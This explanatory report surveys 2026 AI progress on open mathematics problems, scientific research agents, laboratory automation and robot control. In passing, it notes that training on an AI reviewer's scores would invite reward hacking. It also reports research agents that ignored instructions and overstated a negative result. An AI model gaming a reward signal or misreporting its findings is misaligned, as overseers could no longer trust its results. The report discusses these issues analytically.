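| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude, November 20) | Two Lean organisations certified the statement and proof | No person has read all of it |
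| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, November 20) | None outside the team | A data file needed for a key step is missing |

A Lean check establishes that the exact statement in the code follows from accepted axioms. People still have to confirm that the statement means what the authors claim, which is why the two organisations examined both parts of the Riemann proof. The check also does not cover an accompanying ordinary-language paper. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper does not match its Lean proof. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

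It is less certain how unfamiliar the Navier–Stokes problem was to OpenAI's system. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on related equations. According to Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI began its own effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Buckmaster had kept his drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and asked whether the company's model had trained on them. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence. If the model had trained on those drafts, its proof would be much weaker evidence that it can solve unfamiliar problems, even if the proof is correct.

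### How much computing did it take?

OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, and they wrote roughly 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text), according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. OpenAI has not said what this cost. At $40 per million output tokens, the price thezvi gives for Claude Fable 5.2, the output would cost about $5.2 million, about 17,000 times the budget for one Erdős problem.

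Computing power may therefore explain much of the difference between two solutions out of 68 and a famous problem solved within a week. But OpenAI had also switched to a stronger, unreleased model, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. A better test would give one model the same open problems with different amounts of computing power. Epoch has made some attempts with more computing power, but it describes them as less systematic and does not count them toward any model's score.

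Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817, while its runs on the Standard harness cost between $26,098 and $49,791 and scored far lower. After OpenAI announced in August that Astra had solved ten open mathematical problems, users found that older models could solve some of them too. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, cites a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable both proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Such problems may have stayed unsolved mainly because nobody had asked a model to solve them.

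### When the answer is harder to check

These results are strong evidence that models can solve some problems for which they have seen no past examples. They are weaker evidence about fields without automatic checks, where a system cannot discard its failed attempts as easily. Marcus expects Astra, like other recent models, to do best where such checks exist.

Mathematicians' complaints about the Navier–Stokes proof fit that pattern. They think the 166-page paper is technically correct, but James Maynard of Oxford said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it was very hard to extract any understanding from it. OpenAI's system did well at correctness, which Lean can check and reward, but badly at helping readers understand the proof, which only people can judge.

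Researchers can also make a problem less familiar by keeping the task the same and withholding the method. ASI-Bench, a set of 60 research tasks in 11 scientific fields, gives models different amounts of guidance. Across 18 combinations of model and agent, the average score was about 51 out of 100 when the instructions described the full method and about 27 when they gave only the objective and the data. These figures deserve some caution because they come from a press release by Unizen AI, a company promoting its own system's result on the benchmark. If the drop is real, much of the models' apparent scientific skill on these tasks depends on someone having already worked out the method.

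## Can AI systems make scientific discoveries?

Besides working out a method, a scientist has to choose a question worth answering, notice when the method has failed, and persuade other scientists that the result is right. The table divides a project into six steps and shows how soon a researcher can usually tell whether each one went well.

| Step | When a check is usually available |
|---|---|
| Choose a question | Years later, if other scientists build on the answer |
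| Design the study | Within hours if a colleague spots a flaw, otherwise when the results come in |
| Run it | Within minutes for many computer experiments, after days or months for cells, animals or patients |
| Interpret the results | Within minutes for the arithmetic, but ruling out other explanations may take new experiments |
| Revise the plan | After the next round of experiments |
| Convince others | After months for peer review, often years for independent replication |

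Software skill helps most with running a study when the experiment is itself a program, and with the calculations for interpreting the results. The other steps in research rely more on judgement, and a scientist may wait a long time to find out whether that judgement was good.

### Why length matters

Suppose a project involves 50 decisions, any one of which can spoil the result, and a researcher gets each one right 98% of the time. The chance of getting them all right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Halving the error rate raises this to about 61%. Keeping the original error rate but catching and fixing nine out of ten mistakes raises it to about 90%. In a long project, catching mistakes can therefore matter more than making somewhat fewer of them.

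Programmers catch many of their mistakes by running tests. A biologist who picks an unsuitable type of cell in the first week may not find out until the tenth, after nine weeks of work that depend on that choice. The delay also makes the mistake harder to trace, because any decision made since then could explain a disappointing result.

A researcher also has to remember what she has learned during a project, such as why she dropped an idea in March or which instrument reads too high. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task its harness condenses the older parts of the record and can lose details. Memory already made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's scores on short games, and a research project produces a much longer record than a game.

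### Two unpublished research questions

AI research should be a favourable case for AI scientists, because most of the experiments are programs. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public, so the agents could not find the answers online or remember them from training. The human authors of the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation.

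One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. When the researchers surveyed the collaborators beforehand, nine of the 11 who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

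The papers were poor. The original authors gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents struggled when those ideas ran into difficulty.

The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches to the detection problem and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly based on small or artificial tests. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the step from a few failed signals to that conclusion "a huge leap". The agent had more than 100 hours left but did not look for another approach.

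Better information alone would not have saved the projects. Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get reviews from other AI models, and those reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts did. Across 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and ended with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also forgot or ignored instructions as the days went by, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

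A second test on the detection question, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding harness, had much the same outcome. That agent used a realistic dataset, which the first agent had mostly avoided, but it used up its whole budget in just over two days and had little left for writing. By contrast, in an earlier software project by the same team, an agent with a similar setup and an older Claude model built and released an iPhone app without help.

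Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less sympathetic to a different approach. Several of the lead researchers disclose that they publicly doubt AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The researchers also gave the agents no way to finish without a paper, which may have encouraged the weak negative results. These limitations probably didn't lower a good paper's score to a 1 or a 2, but they leave open how often agents would succeed on less ambitious questions.

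AI-written papers have done better in ordinary peer review. Kirgis and colleagues note that the company Sakana submitted three to a conference workshop in 2025 and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Another company, Intology, reported a paper accepted at a main conference after people helped prepare the manuscript. These successes are hard to interpret because a developer can submit many papers and announce only those that get in. If each paper had a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted ten would have an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted. Reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

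Newer models may do better than the ones in these tests. However, the newer models METR tried in November could not design useful tests of AI either, so the weakness in open-ended research seems to have persisted through at least one generation of models.

### Answering a research question someone else has framed

Models do considerably better when an expert has already chosen the question and knows what a good answer contains. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built to test models on such questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Its Olympiad questions resemble those in international school competitions and have short answers, such as a number or a formula. Each of its Research questions is a piece of a larger project and should take a scientist with a doctorate at least three to five hours.

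One Research question asks how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a pigment molecule affects its structure, colour and reactivity. Another language model grades the answer with a ten-point rubric, and seven points count as a success. The rubric gives points, for example, for explaining why older ways of making the molecule allowed little control.

GPT-5.2, the best model in the paper, succeeded on 77% of Olympiad questions and 25% of Research questions. The gap partly reflects the scoring, because a Research answer that earns six points counts as a failure. The question writers also discarded or changed questions that OpenAI's own models answered well, which lowers those models' scores. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2's Research score rose from 18% to 25% between its lowest and highest settings for thinking time.

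Those scores are from late 2025. LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research* lists 38.3% for Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, but lists no other model for comparison. On Terminal-Bench Science, a different benchmark, Vellum reports OpenAI's figures of 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 52.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. Scores on scientific benchmarks are clearly rising along with scores on other benchmarks.

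A high score on FrontierScience would still leave much of the research process untested. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) acknowledges that the benchmark does not assess whether models can generate genuinely new hypotheses or work with physical experiments. The scoring method makes it hard to add a test of new hypotheses. An expert has to know what a good answer looks like to write the list of points, so an answer that surprised the expert might earn very few.

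### The disputed enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a finding that seemed to surprise experts. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes work by the company's new biology laboratory. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Researchers first noticed it as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA, and Anthropic wanted to know whether AI could search for such oddities systematically.

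About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed a string of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unknown protein. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released.

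Anthropic's scientists gave the initial instructions and carried out the laboratory experiments, while the agents decided which leads to follow. The system's function is still unknown. Early experiments suggest that it might be programmable, like CRISPR, but Anthropic published the results before other scientists had reviewed them.

A group at the University of Copenhagen then questioned whether Claude had found the system independently. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched that research.

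The dispute resembles the one over the Navier–Stokes proof, where a mathematician had kept his drafts in OpenAI's coding tool. If material from the Copenhagen group reached Claude, the finding shows little about Claude's ability to make discoveries. Otherwise, Claude found in less than a day something that a team of specialists was already studying, which would be impressive even though the team got there first, because independent rediscovery takes the same skill as discovery. A fair test would repeat the search with a version of Claude whose training ended before the group began sharing its work. Anthropic has not published such a test.

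Even by Anthropic's account, the agents did a fairly narrow part of the research. People chose the broad question and ran the experiments. The agents searched a large digital collection, where checking one more gene takes almost no extra work, and a person could quickly confirm that the repeats were there. The agents ran for a total of almost 20,000 hours, or about ten years of a person's working hours. That much searching is an advantage in any field with a large store of data that nobody has examined closely. It helps much less with finding out what the enzyme does, which takes experiments.

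### Results confirmed in the laboratory

Some earlier AI proposals have passed laboratory tests. In *The Virtual Lab of AI Agents Designs New SARS-CoV-2 Nanobodies* (2025), Swanson and colleagues had a team of language-model agents plan how to design nanobodies, small proteins that can attach to a virus. The agents chose and combined specialised design programs, with occasional guidance from a human researcher. The researchers made and tested 92 designs, and two bound better to recent variants of the coronavirus while still binding well to the original strain.

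Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, took part in more of the steps. It proposed treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and suggested experiments, which people carried out. It then analysed the results and used them to propose another round. In 2025 it identified ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a possible treatment. In a dish, the drug improved the ability of retinal cells to clear away debris, a process that may fail in the disease. Much more evidence would be needed to show that it helps patients.

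In both projects, once the researchers had decided to look for a well-defined property (binding or debris clearance), they could physically test each candidate within days or weeks. The projects are good evidence that AI can contribute to discoveries of this kind, but weaker evidence that it can help when nobody yet knows which property to measure.

### Novices with a language model in the laboratory

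In all these projects, skilled people did the laboratory work. A language model might also help by telling less skilled people what to do, and biology benchmarks suggested that it would. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post for METR (2026) by a co-author of the trial described next.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Seventy-six participants could use the internet but no language models, while the other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The tasks included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type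 used in gene therapy. Participants received goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without them. Experts and practised forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The models might have cut the success rate to a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Even if they had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

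The results for smaller steps were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

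The chat logs help explain the modest benefit. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often supplied wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Novices had trouble recognising these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show how to handle a pipette or what healthy cells look like. People who used the models more were not measurably more successful at growing cells.

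The benefit is much larger when the task stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models outperformed novices with only the internet and, on some tasks, experts. The two studies used different tasks, so the drop in benefit from computer to lab can't be quantified. But they suggest that biology benchmark scores overstate how much a model helps a beginner with physical work.

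Newer models make fewer mistakes, and people are getting better at using them. A trained biologist would also spot many of the errors that misled the novices. The trial therefore doesn't establish an upper limit on how much AI can help a professional laboratory, where lack of practical skill is a much smaller obstacle.

### Laboratories that run themselves

In some laboratories, called closed-loop laboratories, a program chooses an experiment, machines carry it out without human help, and the program uses the result to choose the next one.

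*A mobile robotic chemist* (2020) describes an early example, a wheeled robot built by Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool. The robot moved between ordinary laboratory instruments, mixing ingredients to find a better catalyst for making hydrogen from water with light. In eight days it ran 688 experiments and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it began with.

The robot had ten ingredients or conditions to vary. With only three levels of each, there would be 59,049 combinations, and the robot tested little more than 1% of that number. It could work with so few tests because its program, a form of Bayesian optimisation, used each batch of results to estimate which untried mixtures were most promising or most uncertain. A method like this can learn from hundreds of results, whereas RL on a language model may need millions. But people had chosen the ingredients and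 the quantity to maximise, and the program had no language model or general knowledge of chemistry.

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory attempted more of the scientist's job. It made inorganic powders, used X-rays to identify them, and changed the recipe if the product was wrong. In 2023, its developers reported that it had produced 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described them as new. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The paper argued that the automated analysis had often mistaken known compounds for the predicted ones.

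The A-Lab's robots made powders quickly, but the claim of discovery depended on interpreting those powders correctly, and outside chemists took months to dispute it. Automating experiments can therefore shift the delay to checking the results. Each laboratory was also built for one kind of experiment. A robot that could switch between the varied tasks in an ordinary biology laboratory would need much more general physical skill.

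### How much time can faster thinking save?

Suppose that AI makes the thinking in a project much faster but leaves the experiments as slow as before. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for a similar problem in computing, gives the overall speed-up:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

Here f is the share of the project's time spent on thinking, and k is how many times faster the thinking becomes. If f is 40% and k is 10, the project takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of its former length, a speed-up of 1.56 times. Even if thinking becomes instant, the project still takes 0.6 of its former length, so the speed-up can't exceed 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67 times.

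This limit assumes that the number of experiments stays the same. A researcher who chooses better may need fewer of them, as the Liverpool robot did by skipping most of the possible mixtures. One can include this in the formula by multiplying the experimental share by q, the ratio of the new number of experiments to the old:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) · q + f / k)

The next table keeps f at 0.4 and makes the thinking instant.

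| Experiments needed | Time taken, as a share of the original | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds more | 1.00 | none |
| The same number | 0.60 | 1.67 times |
| Half as many | 0.30 | 3.3 times |
| A tenth as many | 0.06 | 16.7 times |

Choosing experiments well can therefore matter far more than thinking quickly. If a fast AI system chooses badly and needs two-thirds more experiments than a person would, it saves no time. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested chose experiments too weak to answer their questions, so they would be poor at directing a laboratory where each experiment took a month.

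Scientists also need a minimum number of experiments. They usually want at least one decisive test and a repetition of it, and they can't choose the second round before the first has finished. If a drug has to be tried in mice for six months and then in people for two years, the project will take at least two and a half years even if every experiment is chosen perfectly. Running several experiments at once helps only if none depends on the results of the others.

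The lowest value q could reach probably varies a great deal between fields. It may be small where researchers now test thousands of candidates and most fail, as in the search for catalysts or drug molecules. It is likely to stay near one in fields like clinical medicine, where ethics and regulation require most of the trials whatever the expected result.

### Is science checkable enough for RL?

Models would learn to make good choices sooner if developers could train them on those choices directly. Some people expect AI to become especially good at science because experiments test theories, and AI has improved fastest where there are tests to train on.

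The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputes this in an essay on the history of science, written after interviewing Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, about how people recognise scientific progress. Patel argues that it may take decades or centuries to settle whether a major theory is right, and that the evidence available in the meantime can be misleading.

Patel's main example comes from astronomy. If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Ancient critics of the idea saw no shift, and astronomers did not measure one until 1838, because the stars are so far away. When Copernicus revived the idea in 1543, his model was, by Patel's account, less accurate than the older Earth-centred system and no simpler. A training procedure that rewarded theories for fitting the data of 1543 would have favoured the wrong one.

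Patel also compares two planets that astronomers predicted in the same way. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, so Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet must be, and observers found Neptune there in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the theory's prediction, and astronomers proposed another hidden planet, Vulcan. But Vulcan doesn't exist, and Einstein's new theory of gravity explained the discrepancy in 1915. Nobody could have known beforehand that the same reasoning would succeed for Neptune and fail for Vulcan.

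The two cases also differ in how quickly anyone could check them. A telescope could confirm Neptune in one night, but no number of failed searches could rule out Vulcan, which might have been too small or too close to the Sun to see. A reward for confirmed predictions is therefore easier to build than a reward for knowing when to give up. The agent that declared a detector impossible after six failures had the same problem, because no quick test could show whether a seventh approach would have worked.

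Patel's conclusion applies to big conceptual breakthroughs, but most research is more modest. A biochemist can find out within days whether a protein binds to its target, and developers could use such measurements as training rewards if they could afford enough of them. Models trained this way might make many useful discoveries without producing a conceptual breakthrough such as a new theory of gravity.

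Human scientists haven't had quick feedback on great theories either. No one has lived through enough scientific revolutions to learn from trial and error which ideas will last, yet astronomers came to accept that the Earth moves long before 1838. Patel credits a mixture of judgement and rules of thumb that nobody understands well enough to write down. People presumably develop some of that judgement on smaller problems, from teachers and from reading. Whether models can do the same depends on how well training transfers, and in the controlled experiments transfer was uneven and strongest between similar fields.

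AI reviewers could also provide the reward for RL. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer able to judge research reliably could drive quick progress this way, and their agents' reviewer was right to keep rejecting the drafts. But both papers were bad, so the experiment cannot show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one. A reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record, and a model trained on its scores would learn nothing because every attempt would get the same score. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that opinion too much weight. Training a model on such a reviewer's scores would invite reward hacking.

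Patel thinks a community of AI scientists would need members who pursue different ideas stubbornly, even against the evidence. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all elements were whole numbers. Chlorine, at about 35.5, did not fit, and more careful measurements made the problem worse. Almost a century later, scientists realised that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, each with a weight close to a whole number. Prout's followers had been right to persist, but believers in the planet Vulcan also persisted and were wrong. The agents in the shadow evaluations, by contrast, dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours.

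## Do better language and coding models make better robots?

Engineers can train a language model further to output a robot's movements, use it to plan, or have it write programs. Since GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, many researchers have also let a general-purpose model choose each movement directly.

| Role of the language model | What it produces | What turns that into motion |
|---|---|---|
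| Starting point of a vision-language-action model (VLA) | Movements, after training on robot data | The same network |
| Planner | Sub-tasks, such as "pick up the cup" | A smaller, faster controller |
| Programmer | Control code, reward functions or simulations | The program, or a controller trained with it |
| Direct controller | Target positions for the robot's gripper | Software that works out the joint angles |

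The first role depends on training transfer, because learning from text and pictures has to improve a robot's movement. The programmer's role depends on transfer through tools.

### How a VLA works

Developers usually build a VLA from a vision-language model (VLM), which is a language model that also accepts images. The VLA repeats this cycle:

1. A part of the network called the vision encoder converts camera images into lists of numbers.
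2. The language model processes those numbers together with an instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate".
3. An output layer converts the result into a movement of the gripper, or a short sequence of movements.
4. The robot makes the movement, and the cameras take new images.

A VLM has not learned to output movements, so the developer trains it on demonstrations. People often record these by teleoperation, which means steering the robot directly. In a simple version, training reduces the average of

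‖a − â‖² + BCE(g, ĝ)

Here a is the movement in the demonstration and â is the movement the model predicted. Similarly, g is the gripper's actual setting, open or closed, and ĝ is the predicted setting. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the model becomes more confident in the wrong setting. The formula doesn't measure whether the task succeeded, so a model can match the demonstrations closely and still close its gripper a centimetre short of the cup.

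Google DeepMind's RT-2 made this approach prominent in 2023. It represented movements as tokens, so a VLM could produce them the same way it produces words. In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 succeeded roughly twice as often as its predecessor in unfamiliar situations. The two models also differed in size and design, so the VLM's earlier training may not explain the whole improvement.

### Swapping in a different vision-language model

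If general ability carries over to movement, a VLA built on a better VLM should control a robot better. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLM4VLA*. They gave nine VLMs the same kind of small output layer, trained each one on the same demonstrations and tested it in three simulators. The table shows five of the nine. The Calvin score is the average number of tasks completed in a sequence of five, and the other scores are success rates.

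| VLM | Parameters of the VLA | Calvin | SimplerEnv | Libero-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KosMos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3VL-2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Paligemma-1 | 2.9 billion | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3VL-30B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

Starting from a VLM clearly helped, since performance collapsed on Calvin and SimplerEnv when the researchers trained the network from scratch. VLMs that were better at answering questions about images also did better on Calvin, but the other two benchmarks showed no apparent relation. The largest model did worse on both than KosMos-2, which is about one-eighteenth its size.

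Some of this disorder is probably chance. Each SimplerEnv score comes from only 96 trials, so two equally good models could often differ by ten points. The researchers also reported each model's best result across several saved versions and settings, which increases the role of chance.

Extra training on related skills did not help either. One VLM improved by about 20% at pointing to locations in an image, yet the VLA built from it controlled the robot no better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is vision. When they kept one model's vision encoder fixed during robot training, its success rate on SimplerEnv fell from 46.8% to 25.5%. Keeping the word embeddings, which convert words into numbers, fixed made little difference, but this is a weak test of whether language matters because the rest of the language model could still change.

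A further experiment gives stronger evidence that vision matters. The researchers trained a VLM to predict the movements of real robots, then turned it into a VLA whose vision encoder stayed fixed. The success rate was 27.6% without the prediction training, 28.0% when that training updated only the language part, and 45.7% when it also updated the vision encoder. The features that help a model describe a picture therefore seem to differ from those that help it control a robot.

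*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) fits this account. It kept the robot training the same and changed only the VLM's weights, which raised success by 7.6 to 21.4 points. The better weights came from additional pretraining designed for robots, not from a generally stronger VLM.

Neither study varied how well the VLM could program. To measure what coding contributes, researchers could train one copy of a VLM on extra code and another on extra text, then train both into VLAs on the same demonstrations. A large effect seems unlikely at these model sizes, since even skills much closer to robotics carried over poorly.

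### Unfamiliar rooms and tasks

VLAs often do much worse when their surroundings change. RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks, repeats some of them with the objects randomly arranged. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that VLAs and similar models keep a median of only 12% to 16% of their original success rate in these repeats. A model that had succeeded half the time would then succeed in 6% to 8% of trials. Astra kept 87% of its original success rate.

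Independent tests of particular VLAs are scarcer and smaller. ETH Robotics Club's *GR00T N1.6* describes a student test of Nvidia's model in simulation. The model picked up a can in none of 20 trials as released, and in all 20 after training on data from the type of robot used in the test. University of Pennsylvania researchers tested π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, in a laboratory new to the model. GRASP Lab's *Pi0 Experiment in the Wild* covers more than 300 of their trials and calls the model promising, but the researchers chose whatever tasks interested them, so the results do not give a success rate on a fixed benchmark.

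Most claims that robots can do entirely new tasks come from companies. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence said that its π0.7 model could perform tasks it had never explicitly trained on, with a person coaching it in plain language (BusinessGhana, *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can*). In August, Generalist claimed that its latest model could learn a new task from one human demonstration. Skild AI then claimed that its model could learn new tasks of up to ten minutes from a single video. Understanding AI (2026) reports both of these later claims but gives no success rates.

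Results are more detailed for tasks that a company has prepared for. In 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 household challenges, such as opening doors and peeling an orange. Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within about three and a half months. The robot needed training on 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, to turn a sock inside out. Across the tasks, the robot succeeded in 52% of attempts, and it took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task.

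### A planner above a faster controller

Engineers often divide the work between two models because large language models are too slow to control moving joints. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, estimates that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second. The language models in the study could produce one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without reasoning first.

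In a planner-and-controller design, a language model picks the next sub-task based on the current scene, and a smaller network turns that sub-task into rapid movements. The cycle then repeats with an updated view of the scene. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics pairs a vision-language model with a smaller action model in this way, according to *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026).

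To find out what a language model adds, Berman and colleagues had several language models supervise a VLA called MolmoAct in simulated kitchens. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. On 40 standard tasks, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone. Claude Mythos Preview, the best model at moving the arm unaided, lowered performance more than two older Claude models did because it overrode good proposals too often.

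The supervisors were more useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete. The strongest language models raised the success rate slightly, but only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share. A supervisor therefore seems most valuable when the controller faces a new task, provided it can recognize when not to intervene.

The robot company Galbot obtained better results with Astra. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports 48% success on a selection of RoboDojo tasks when Astra was combined with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 controller. π0.5 alone averages about 7% across the whole benchmark, but the two figures cover different tasks, so the difference does not measure Astra's contribution. Galbot also had Astra directly control a simulated walking robot for 30 seconds. This took 250 calls to the model at almost 40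 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours, with the simulation paused during each call.

### A language model that moves the arm itself

A robot arm bolted to a table can wait for its next command without falling over, so a slow model can move it directly. When Berman and colleagues tested direct control in simulation, models completed between 0% and 5.5% of tasks. Astra did considerably better two months later.

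In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Astra 50 times on each of RoboDojo's 42 tasks. At each turn, Astra received three camera views and the positions of both arms, then chose where to move one or both grippers. Ordinary software calculated the joint movements. Astra's average success rate was 22.5%, higher than that of all 40 robot models on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, with the same software, had a success rate of 0.9%.

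The average hides large differences in results across RoboDojo's five categories. The table compares Astra with DM0.5, the best of the 40 robot models at the time.

| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended tasks | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra did best on tasks that depended on understanding the request. It arranged numbered blocks into the largest possible number in 60% of trials, while no robot model exceeded 5%. But it never managed to insert tubes into a rack, and it built a tower in only 2% of trials, compared with 79% for the best robot model. In one failed attempt, it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. The gap between understanding and execution was clearest in a mahjong task, where Astra could identify the right tile but completed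 none of its 50 trials, while the best robot model completed 90%.

Recognising objects and following instructions therefore seem to carry over from language models much better than handling contact, timing movements or coordinating two hands. The comparison with the robot models somewhat favours Astra, because it also received a written description of each task and its scoring stages. It is also unclear which ability was missing when a model failed, and some failures may come from misjudging where things are. In the Anthropic study, a cursor that reported the object and distance at any point in the image raised Mythos Preview's success on ten tasks from 6% to 32%.

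Perception also caused trouble on a physical robot dog, the same type Anthropic used in its earlier Project Fetch. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed a small bin ahead and judged it safe to continue because the bin was to the left of a mark on its camera image. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg on it and dragged the bin a couple of metres. None of the models in the study steered the robot around a full loop of the office corridors.

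Astra's sudden improvement would be strong evidence of transfer if OpenAI trained the model without robot data. *JustRUA* (2026) discusses the Astra studies alongside work on general models that receive "no robot training at all". But the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder says OpenAI pretrained Astra on teleoperation data and first-person videos. His claim is unconfirmed, but if it is true, Astra's skill may come largely from learning about physical work directly, and would show little about what better coding alone can do for robots.

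### Writing programs for robots

A coding model can also control a robot by writing a program. It reads the instructions for the robot's software, writes code to find objects and move the arm, runs the code, and revises it after seeing what happened. Success depends heavily on the building blocks people provide, such as a ready-made command for grasping. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models and found that success fell when the researchers removed these building blocks. More attempts and structured feedback recovered some of the loss. The seven tasks ranged from lifting a cube to work with two arms, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*.

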